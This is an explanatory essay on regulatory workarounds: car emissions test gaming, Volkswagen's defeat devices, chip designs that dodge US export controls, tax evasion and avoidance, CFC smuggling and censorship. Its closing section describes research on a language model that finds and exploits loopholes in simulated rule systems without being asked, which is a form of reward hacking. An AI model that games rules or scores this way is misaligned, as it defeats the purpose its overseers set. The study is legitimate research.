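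Old drugs can do more damage than new ones. Bulgaria reported more than 100 deaths related to fentanyl in 2024 and 2025, several times the number that all EU countries linked to orphines over a similar period. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* lists two federal trafficking cases in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020 that involved substances covered by the class ban. Cases involving fentanyl itself rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024. Even a class ban that stopped every new variant would not have prevented those cases, because trafficking in fentanyl was already illegal.

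## How do firms respond to thresholds and tests?

A ban on a named molecule leaves similar molecules legal, and a numerical limit leaves products just within it legal. Suppose a rule forbids the export of chips with a speed of 100 or more. A maker whose best chip runs at 120 will sell one that runs at 99, if it can, rather than one that runs at 50. If the rule limits only one feature, the maker can weaken that feature and leave the rest of the chip unchanged.

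Firms can also exploit a fixed test. Officials can't follow a car for its whole life, so they measure its efficiency under a few conditions that carmakers know in advance. A carmaker can improve the result by making the car more efficient everywhere or only under those conditions, and the second is usually cheaper. When carmakers choose the second, the rating becomes a less reliable measure of efficiency on the road, an example of Goodhart's law.

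### Cars prepared for the laboratory

The EU announced limits on new cars' carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in 2007, adopted them in 2009 and began enforcing them in 2012. The limits apply to the average emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sells. No manufacturer met them at the start. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) calculates that manufacturers would have been fined an average of €1,250 per car if they had left their cars unchanged. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to CO2 ratings.

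The ratings came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test in which a driver ran the car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds for about twenty minutes. Carmakers paid the companies that ran the test, and the rules did not expressly stop carmakers from modifying the car. According to media and industry accounts, carmakers removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams and overinflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run best at the test speeds.

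Reynaert and Sallee measured the result with Dutch fuel-card records from 266,000 drivers, most of them in company cars. Official fuel consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for models released in 2006 to less than 4 for those released in 2014. On the road, it fell only from about 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. On-road consumption exceeded the official figure by about 12% for the oldest models in the data and almost 55% for the newest. They estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

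Changes in driving habits don't explain the growing gap well. It grew by at least 34 percentage points in every version of the analysis, including those that allowed for the season, the distance each person drove and the age of the car. It grew at all ten carmakers compared, and its size did not come to vary more between models. A limit on average emissions should widen the gap across a carmaker's whole range, because the carmaker gains from a lower rating on any model. But every carmaker in Europe faced the limits at the same time, so the case for gaming rests largely on when the gap grew.

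*From Laboratory to Road* (2017), by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), reports that official CO2 emissions from cars fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 118 by 2016. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), using only the fuel logs of German drivers, found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. The gap also depends on who is driving. The ICCT's analysis of eight European countries put it at 42% overall, 45% for company cars and 39% for private ones, according to Auto Express' *Real-world and official fuel economy gap grows*.

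### A car that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on tests for a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise an emissions test. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

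Taping a car's seams improves its test result because the car is measured in an unusual condition, and it works without any device to detect the test. Volkswagen's cars had software that detected a test and changed how the car ran. US and EU law banned such "defeat devices", so Volkswagen was evading a rule and had to hide what it was doing. Most preparation for the NEDC, by contrast, was gaming that the rules tolerated.

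The line between the two was less clear for other diesel cars. Many reduced their NOx controls in cool weather, and their makers relied on an exception in EU law for protecting the engine. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software was a defeat device if it kept the controls fully on only between 15°C and 33°C. The court found that the exception would rarely allow such software, so some carmakers had been breaking the law without knowing it.

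Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The EU was already preparing a similar test, and since September 2017 new models have had to pass it for NOx and fine particles. Routes, traffic and weather vary, so it is harder to prepare a car for this test or write software that recognises it. The limit was loose at first, allowing 2.1 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. A car's CO2 rating still comes from a laboratory test.

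### A better test and a fuel meter

The EU began replacing the NEDC in 2017 with a more realistic laboratory test, the WLTP. The gap for German drivers fell to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, then grew to 14.1% for 2022, according to ICCT (2024). Díaz and colleagues revised the method and found a gap of 11% to 12% for 2021–2023, also rising.

Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines, including hybrids, have also had a meter that records their total fuel use and distance. Garages and manufacturers collect the readings, so researchers no longer have to rely on drivers who choose to log their fuel. Díaz and colleagues found, in readings from nearly 8 million cars, that ordinary cars and hybrids without a plug emitted 18% more CO2 than their official values if registered in 2021 and 19% more if registered in 2023.

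The meters showed a much larger error for plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge. Their emissions exceeded the official values by 265% for cars registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023. On average, a plug-in hybrid from 2023 therefore emitted about five times its official value, and the few diesel ones emitted more than eight times theirs.

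The error comes mainly from a formula that assumes how much people drive on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre with its engine on and nothing on battery power. If the formula assumes 80% of the distance is electric, the official value is 30 grams. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, the car emits an average of 105 grams, or 3.5 times as much. If the carmaker then fits a bigger battery and the formula assumes 90%, the official value halves to 15 grams. With the same driving habits, the car still emits 105 grams, which is seven times the new official value.

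Something like this may be happening with plug-in hybrids. In Autocar Philippines' *Plug-in hybrid cars emit more pollution than official CO2 ratings*, Peter Mock, ICCT's European director, says that new models with longer electric ranges have not led to a higher share of electric driving. Calling this cheating by carmakers would be unfair, since regulators wrote the formula and drivers decide whether to plug in. But carmakers benefit from the formula's mistake. Öko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025) finds that plug-in hybrids contribute significantly to meeting the EU's limits.

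Average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%, and that fully electric cars were responsible for that fall. Among cars with combustion engines, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

So far the meters have done more to inform regulators than to change carmakers' obligations. EU law requires the European Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could use the readings to adjust carmakers' results from 2030. The Commission corrected the plug-in formula in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027, but New Energy World reports that an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze future corrections. If fines come to depend on the meters, carmakers will have a reason to manipulate them too. That should be harder than preparing a car for one test, because a meter covers all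 of a car's driving and carmakers have to demonstrate its accuracy.

### Do car buyers lose from gaming?

Gaming misleads buyers about fuel costs, but it also saves carmakers money, and they may pass some of the saving on. Reynaert and Sallee simulated both effects in the Dutch car market of 2007. They assumed that carmakers had to cut average emissions by 5%, and that they achieved the whole cut by gaming and fooled every buyer. The table compares this with honest compliance, except in the first row, where there is no emissions limit.

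| Change in buyers' welfare, € per household | From choosing the wrong car | From prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emissions limit | −17 | −7 | −24 |
| Limit, and honest carmakers would sell a different mix of cars | −17 | +232 | +215 |
| Limit, and honest carmakers could add cheap fuel-saving technology | −17 | −358 | −375 |

Whether buyers gain from gaming depends on what carmakers would have done otherwise. In the second row, honest carmakers would have to raise prices to steer people towards efficient cars, and the median price would rise by €1,860. Gaming spares buyers that increase, which benefits them far more than the misleading labels harm them. In the third row, honest compliance would save buyers more on fuel than the technology costs, so gaming deprives them of that net saving.

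None of these totals includes damage to the climate. In the second case, gaming leaves average emissions per car about 6% higher than honest compliance would. Buyers' gains come from escaping the policy, so gaming a well-designed limit still harms society overall, though it could help if the limit was too strict. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that complying by changing the mix of cars would be worthwhile only if avoiding a tonne of CO2 was worth €286, more than conventional estimates.

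Their simulation also shows how competition spreads gaming. With the limit in place, a carmaker that games alone raises its profits by 38%, compared with 20% without the limit. If everyone else games, the only honest carmaker loses 16% of its profits, so a manager who would prefer to comply honestly may find it too expensive.

### Chips designed around a limit

American limits on AI chips drew a response much sooner. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on its interconnect, the link that lets many chips work together. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could therefore avoid the licence requirement by slowing only the A100's interconnect and keeping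 its processing speed.

Nvidia sold the result in China as the A800, with an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second, and made a similar version of the newer H100 called the H800. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, classes both as legal circumvention. In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect limit and tightened the limits on processing. Rhodium Group's *All In* interprets this as a signal to designers that chips for the Chinese market were not worth the effort. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

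The press reported on Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, before the October 2023 rule took effect. Its processing performance was far below the new limit, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when running a finished model rather than training one. BIS had not limited memory speed. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, about 17 months after the first reports of the chip.

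| US action | Product or route that followed | Months to the workaround | Next US step |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022: licences for chips above both limits | A800 (November 2022) | 1 | October 2023 rule, 11 months later |
| Same rule | H800 (March 2023) | 5 | October 2023 rule, 7 months later |
| Same rule | Renting chips through the cloud (reported March 2023) | 5 | November 2026 rule, 44 months later |
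| Same rule | Smuggling (reported June 2023) | 8 | October 2023 rule covers more countries, 4 months later |
| October 17, 2023: new processing limits; licences for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | H20 (reported November 2023) | 1 | Licence requirement in April 2025, 17 months later |
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule, extending controls worldwide | – | – | BIS announces in May 2025 that it will not enforce the rule |
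| April 2025: licences for the H20 | – | – | US agrees in July 2025 to grant licences |
| May 2025: BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Possible unlicensed sales to foreign subsidiaries | Disputed | Guidance on May 31, 2026, 12 months later |
| September 30, 2025: controls on affiliates of blacklisted firms | – | – | Suspended from November 10, 2025, for one year |
| January 13, 2026: individual review of licences for the H200 | Legal sales become possible | – | – |
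| November 19, 2026: licences for data centres that rent to Chinese firms, and for five more countries | Too early to tell | – | – |

The one-month responses make Nvidia look faster than it was. The government had already told the company that the A100 and H100 would need licences, and CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* dates the first disclosure to September 1, 2022. In a statement quoted by Gamers Nexus, Nvidia was already talking about supplying Chinese customers with "alternative products". Slowing part of an existing chip also takes much less work than designing a new one. The dates for cloud rental and smuggling come from press reports, so both may have started earlier.

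### Subsidiaries and rented chips

Other workarounds changed who bought the chip or where it was, rather than the chip itself. The 2022 rule depended mainly on the destination, so a Chinese company could try to buy through a subsidiary in another country. The October 2023 rule required a licence for any buyer with a parent company based in China, wherever the buyer was.

That restriction became less certain in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Some companies may have thought that this also freed Chinese subsidiaries abroad from the older requirement. BIS (2026) said in guidance on May 31 that the older requirement had applied all along. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month enforcement gap, but officials dispute that there was any gap, and the guidance came only about twelve months after the announcement.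 Withdrawing a rule caused the confusion, so repeal can also create a workaround.

A company can rent computing power instead of importing chips, for example by sending its data to a server in Malaysia and getting the results back. BIS (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around limits on physical shipments. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports heightened concern that China could rent Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia.

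According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports that the company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have reached China.

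The new rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). This measure is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. A company that wanted 3,000 could try renting 750 from each of four data centres, so the rule's effect will depend on whether officials can add up one customer's rentals across data centres.

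### How much computing power did the controls deny?

For more than a year, the H20 was the best chip Chinese companies could legally buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that it is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, a later version of the H100. Suppose Chinese companies buy a million H20s in a year, about what analysts expected for 2024, and would otherwise have bought a million H200s. The H20s provide as much processing power as about 167,000 H200s, so the limit denies the companies about 83% of the processing power they would have bought.

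Smuggling reduces that figure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all the smuggled chips were as powerful as the H200, 140,000 of them would reduce the share denied to about 69%, and 300,000 would reduce it to 53%. Counting rented chips would lower it further. The calculation also probably overstates the effect of the controls, because Nvidia could not have supplied a million extra H200s during a worldwide shortage. The H20's fast memory also made it more useful for running models than its processing power suggests.

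The controls seem to have denied China a good deal of computing power despite the workarounds. They also led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments after the April 2025 decision. Officials then relaxed the controls in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for H200 licences with case-by-case review. If BIS grants the licences, the legal ceiling rises about sixfold, which no redesigned chip had achieved. The government also put a 25% tariff on covered chips that companies import for customers outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

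According to GPS Daily's *The US-China chip war in dates*, Beijing reportedly barred companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025 to make them choose Chinese ones. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that American limits and Chinese policy together would strengthen China's chip industry. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, and China had wanted to make its own chips long before the American controls began in 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips.

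### New capabilities and new labels

Most of these workarounds created no new capability. Taped seams and Volkswagen's software improved test results without improving the car. The A800 and H800 were existing chips with a slower interconnect, and the H20 was a weaker chip from the same family as the H100. Firms also used foreign subsidiaries to change the buyer's location and cloud rental to change the chip's location, but the chips did the same work.

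*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) finds that carmakers cut their emission ratings by 14% between 1998 and 2011, using both new technology and gaming. Plug-in hybrids involve both. They can drive on electricity, but the official formula also gives carmakers credit for electric driving that never takes place.

In the chip case, new capabilities appeared mainly among the Chinese companies the controls were meant to hold back. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes them as getting more out of midrange chips such as the H800 while expanding their own semiconductor research. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to make up for the chips' slower interconnect.

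A regulator can often undo relabelling by changing a definition or a test. BIS took a year to do this for Nvidia's A800 chip, while the EU began replacing the NEDC emissions test ten years after it announced its CO2 limits. A regulator can't use the same method to undo a new capability that a firm has developed while adapting. BIS stopped sales of the H800, but DeepSeek kept the software it had written for that chip.

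## When do regulators gain ground?

Changing a definition or a test usually blocks one workaround at a time, but in a few areas regulators have made a whole class of workarounds rare. Some of the clearest examples are in tax, because tax authorities sometimes audit people at random and can therefore roughly estimate what they miss.

### Income that someone else reports

Danish employers report wages to the tax authority, and banks report interest. Taxpayers report most other income themselves, including profits from self-employment. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) compared the two kinds of income in an experiment with more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

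Danish taxpayers failed to declare well under 1% of the income that someone else reported to the tax authority, but roughly 40% of the income that no one else reported. Someone else reported about 95% of all income, so people evaded tax on only about 2% overall. Audits miss some cash payments, so the true difference between the two rates is probably larger.

The audits and letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that others reported, almost all of which people already declared. This suggests that Danes pay tax on their wages largely because they can't hide them, rather than simply because wage earners are more honest than the self-employed.

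To hide wages, an employee would need the employer to lie too. The employer usually has no reason to, because wages reduce its taxable profit, and in a large firm too many people would know about the lie. The tax authority only has to compare the wage the employee reports with the one the employer reports. In Ashby's terms, it can answer every way of misstating a wage with the same response.

### Foreign bank accounts

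For a long time, people could avoid this comparison by keeping money abroad. A tax authority could ask another country about a particular person's account, but it first had to suspect that person. Governments announced the Common Reporting Standard in 2014 to remove this obstacle. Under the standard, banks report accounts held by foreign residents to their own government, which automatically passes the information to the owner's country. The exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 countries were taking part by 2023.

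*Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that before 2013 households held financial wealth equal to about 10% of world GDP in tax havens, most of it undeclared. Households have kept the money offshore, but the untaxed share has shrunk by about two-thirds. In the report's central scenario, 27% of offshore financial wealth escaped tax in 2022.

Nobody can observe hidden wealth directly, and later work has made the success look less certain. Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* found that the exchange of bank data may have closed up to 70% of the offshore tax gap in Denmark. But tax havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers think they hold. Using data from 26 countries, Boas, Collin and colleagues estimated in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* that the system covers between 38% and 93% of offshore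 wealth, even in the group with the best records. An account that no bank reports isn't necessarily untaxed, since its owner may declare it anyway.

One weakness is that the duty to report doesn't always fall on a bank. Collin studied leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man and found that the rules freed it from reporting 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. The duty passed to smaller entities with less reason to comply. This was only one bank, but Parrinello describes the same problem more generally. If a wealthy family controls the investment company that has to report on it, third-party reporting becomes self-reporting, and the Danish results suggest that evasion is then likely to rise.

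The standard also left out property. In *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) looked at British property purchases by companies from the tax havens most exposed to the new rules. They estimate that investors put between £16 billion and £19 billion into UK property from 2013 to 2016 in response to the standard. They think that, worldwide, about a quarter of the money that left tax havens because of the standard ended up in property.

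Governments made much less progress against profit shifting by multinational companies in the same decade. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that these companies shifted $1 trillion of profits to tax havens in 2022, and find no clear effect from earlier reforms, though shifting might have grown more without them. An independent party already has a record of a bank balance, but where a multinational earns its profit depends on the prices its own subsidiaries charge one another, which is harder for an outsider to check.

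More than 140 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals' profits. Without exceptions, it would have raised the equivalent of about 9% of global corporate tax revenue. Governments then added exceptions that cut this to less than 5%. One exception lets a company pay less than 15% if it has enough staff and assets in a low-tax country, which gives it a reason to move its factories there as well as the profits it reports.

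### Making advisers disclose their schemes

Tax authorities can also try to learn about a workaround before many people use it. Since 2004, Britain has required promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to describe them to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, soon after putting them on sale. Before then, HMRC found most schemes by reading tax returns, which could arrive many months after a scheme went on sale. HMRC also gives each disclosed scheme a number, which users must put on their tax returns.

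Disclosure let the government react much faster. On March 5, 2012, HMRC received details of a scheme that used property businesses to create artificial losses. Eight days later, ministers announced a change in the law, which Parliament made effective from the day of the announcement. Few schemes would earn back their design cost in eight days. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) counts 93 changes to tax law to counter avoidance between 2004 and 2012, though the government might have made some of them without the disclosures. It also reports that promoters responded to narrow changes with variants of the old schemes.

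The number of schemes that promoters disclosed fell sharply, according to HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* (2020).

| Tax year | Schemes disclosed |
|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 503 |
| 2005–06 | 607 |
| 2007–08 | 277 |
| 2009–10 | 177 |
| 2011–12 | 129 |
| 2012–13 | 77 |
| 2013–14 | 38 |
| 2014–15 | 9 |
| 2018–19 | 16 |

These figures exaggerate the progress, because the number of disclosures depends on promoters' willingness to disclose as well as on how many schemes there are. Until 2014, users of a scheme could generally keep the disputed tax until HMRC won in court, which often took years. Parliament then let HMRC demand the money up front, and disclosure of a scheme was one of the things that could trigger the demand. This made schemes less attractive, but it also gave promoters a strong reason not to disclose them. Disguised remuneration schemes pay people with "loans"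 they never have to repay. Disclosures of the ones HMRC was pursuing fell to zero, but the number of people using a scheme stayed about the same.

Most of the fall in disclosures came before 2014, so the new power can't explain all of it. But use of disclosed schemes was rising in those earlier years, even as disclosures of new ones fell. Taxpayers reported about 10,000 uses in each of 2010–11 and 2011–12, more than in any earlier year.

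The amount of tax lost is a better measure. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) puts the annual loss from schemes sold to individuals at about £0.5 billion, down from £1.5 billion in 2005–06. HMRC's *Illustrative tax gap by behaviour* (2025) gives only £0.2 billion for 2023–24, but it uses a different method, so the lower figure may not reflect a further fall. HMRC also thinks only 20 to 30 promoters remain, down from between 50 and 100 in 2012.

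The large accountancy firms mostly left the market, and the remaining promoters are harder to influence. Few belong to professional bodies, so they have less of a reputation to protect. Hubbard (2023), in *Effect of DOTAS on the avoidance landscape*, considers the disclosure rules a critical factor in the decline of avoidance, but thinks they drove most of the remaining avoidance "underground".

Weak penalties may have helped these promoters survive. By 2012 HMRC had secured 11 penalties of £5,000 each, £55,000 in total, against promoters for failing to disclose schemes. A promoter could usually avoid a penalty by getting a lawyer's opinion that the scheme didn't need disclosing. HMRC later gained the power to order promoters to stop selling a scheme, and by the end of 2024 it had issued 21 penalties, totaling more than £41 million, for ignoring these orders.

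Much of the remaining avoidance goes through umbrella companies, which employ temporary workers on behalf of recruitment agencies. The UK government's *Tackling non-compliance in the umbrella company market* (2024) estimates that at least 275,000 people worked in 2022–23 for umbrella companies that failed to meet their tax obligations. According to its *Umbrella company market* (2025), the government decided to make the agencies responsible for the payroll tax from April 2026. An agency with regular clients has more to lose than an umbrella company that can close and reopen under another name. The change therefore moves the duty to a party with a reason to comply, which the bank data rules failed to do on the Isle of Man.

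Marketed avoidance was always a small part of unpaid tax, so even a large fall in it reduces the total only slightly. HMRC's *Tax gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) puts unpaid tax at 6.4% of all tax due in 2024–25, down from 7.5% in 2005–06. This improvement is hard to interpret because HMRC had just raised its estimate for 2023–24 from 5.3% to 6% (ICAEW, *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities*, 2026).

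### Few producers and a legal substitute

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals was a more complete success. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. CFCs drift upward and help destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and trade on a fixed timetable. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. The world has now eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

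A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could regulate the producers instead of millions of users. Those companies could also make the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, stood to gain customers for its new chemicals when the old ones became illegal. The rule led mostly to the kind of innovation governments wanted. Advanced AI chips also have few makers, which may be one reason the export controls denied China as much computing power as they did.

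CFC smuggling still became a serious problem in the 1990s. Developing countries could legally make CFCs for years after rich countries had stopped, and American owners of old air conditioners wanted cheap refills. Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to import. In 1997 governments agreed to require licences for imports and exports. The illegal trade delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not prevent it, because the damage depends on the total amount released and the remaining legal stock kept shrinking.

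Scientists can also measure the result without relying on reported figures, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that CFC-11 emissions had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Rigby, Park and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Scientists couldn't locate the rest because other regions had too few stations nearby. China stepped up enforcement, and global emissions fell back within a few years.

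The main substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the HFC that became standard in car air conditioning warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. That is still less than a seventh of the warming caused by a tonne of the CFC it replaced. In 2016, governments agreed to phase HFCs down too.

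### When a leak doesn't matter

China's internet censorship has a well-known workaround, yet it achieves much of what the government wants. Anyone who installs a virtual private network (VPN) can reach blocked foreign sites. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts found that only about 5% of urban residents in a survey did so. Most of the others didn't know about the block, saw no need to get around it or didn't want the bother, and few cited fear of punishment. Roberts compares this friction to a tax on information, which most people avoid by reading something else.

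The government can tolerate the remaining 5% because it only needs to limit how many people read a story. Friction would be a poor way to control something that can do great damage if a single person gets it.

The success of censorship also depends on people not wanting the information very much. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. About half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news. When the researchers temporarily paid students to read such news, many kept reading it afterwards. So a lack of interest partly explains the low use of VPNs, though censorship may help cause that lack of interest.

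Friction can fail when a government suddenly blocks something people already use. China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of September 2014. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) found that many users responded by getting VPNs. Once they had made the effort to get a VPN for Instagram, they could reach other blocked sites too, and they began using Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier.

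### Precise rules and broad standards

Regulators who lack these advantages can still choose the form of the law. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles this before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of the decision to a court or official afterward.

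Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply. Suppose a rule costs £10 million to draft and each case under it costs £100 in advice and enforcement, while a standard costs £1 million to draft and £1,000 for each case. The rule is cheaper if it will govern more than 10,000 cases. If people find workarounds and the legislature has to redraft the rule three times, at £10 million each time, the rule is cheaper only above about 43,000 cases. Standards should therefore do best against conduct that is rare, varied and designed to escape rules.

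However, standards may not stay broad. McBarnet and Whelan (1991) studied avoidance, which they call creative compliance, in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*. Broad principles are meant to prevent it, but companies press regulators for guidance on what the principles allow, and that guidance can become a new set of rules to work around. Regulators have good reason to provide it, because honest companies need to know what is allowed.

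British courts have moved towards a broader reading of tax law. In 1936 they accepted that people could arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. In 1981 they began to look at a series of transactions as a whole, so that a taxpayer couldn't defend each artificial step separately. But judges still have to find Parliament's purpose mainly in the words of the statute. In a 2011 case, one judge reluctantly ruled for taxpayers who had received benefits that Parliament "cannot possibly have intended".

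### General anti-avoidance rules

Many countries have tried to solve that problem with a general anti-avoidance rule. It lets the tax authority or a court disregard an artificial arrangement and tax people as if they had done the ordinary thing. The rule can cover workarounds that nobody had invented when the legislature passed it.

The rule works largely by making the outcome of a scheme less certain. In the earlier example with a burden of $2 million, raising the chance that a court rejects the workaround from 10% to just over 30% would deter the inventor, but deterring a copier would take a chance of more than 53%. A company with an unusual but sensible transaction may face the same uncertainty, and may drop the transaction or pay for extensive legal advice. Officials also gain bargaining power, since the threat of invoking the rule could persuade someone to pay tax that a court would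 not have required.

Britain tried to limit these costs. An independent review led by the barrister Graham Aaronson advised against a broad rule and recommended a narrow one aimed at abusive schemes, which Parliament adopted in 2013. The rule applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action, and HMRC must seek an independent panel's opinion before using it. As a result, the rule doesn't cover many schemes that are merely clever. It is hard to tell how much the rule reduced avoidance, because a year later HMRC gained the power to demand disputed tax up front, which could also have reduced it.

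### Forbidden unless permitted

Licensing goes further and makes everything in a field illegal until an official approves it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. The regulator no longer has to find each new product and pass a rule against it, because a product nobody foresaw starts out illegal.

Licensing removes many opportunities for avoidance, but the rules still have to define what needs a license. Firms can try to stay outside that definition, as Spree Bar's vendor did. They can also ignore the requirement, as sellers of unauthorized nicotine vapes did, so the regulator still has to catch evasion.

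The cost in lost activity can be large. Suppose firms would launch 1,000 new products, 20 of which would each do £50 million of damage. If a licensing agency catches all 20, it prevents £1 billion of damage. But if delaying the other 980 costs £2 million each, the total is almost £2 billion. The agency may not notice this loss, because hardly anyone hears about useful products that their inventors abandoned, while people can see the damage from products it wrongly approved.

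Officials who can refuse permission can also demand favours or protect established firms from competitors. Delaware's special bills for individual companies raised suspicions of this kind in the nineteenth century. Licensing policy can also change quickly while the underlying limit stays the same, as happened with H200 chips in January 2026.

A regulator could reduce some of these costs by revising its rules as it learns. Hurwitz and Manne, in *Regulating into Uncertainty*, borrow an example from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which traffic lights adjust their timing each morning to the previous day's traffic. The timing is flawed at first but improves as the system corrects its errors. Hurwitz and Manne acknowledge that such an agency would need even more delegated authority than agencies have now, and that courts might object to rules that change in response to unpredictable events. Firms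 would also find it harder to plan investments under rules that might change next year, even if they intended to comply.

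## What does AI change for those who find loopholes and those who close them?

Many firms comply with a rule because searching for a way around it costs too much and may fail. In the earlier example with a burden of $2 million, a working design saved $1.4 million over the year, so a search costing $0.8 million was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above about 57%. If AI cuts the cost of the search to $0.1 million, a chance of 8% is enough. At a burden of $1 million, the inventor used to lose money, but the cheaper search is worthwhile at any chance above 25%.

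A regulator can run the same search on a draft rule and close the loopholes it finds before the rule takes effect. AI could therefore raise or lower the replacement rate. Much depends on how good AI is at finding loopholes and on whether firms or regulators act on the results first.

### Loopholes nobody asked for

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes without being told to look for them. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real rules that authorities tightened after people exploited them, such as the US rule on share trading by company insiders. Liu and colleagues removed the later amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those same systems in invented worlds.

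The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small one that anyone can download. It read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan for getting a high score. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the part of society. It translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their consequences and calculated the score. The first model never saw the list, so it couldn't try one combination of actions after another.

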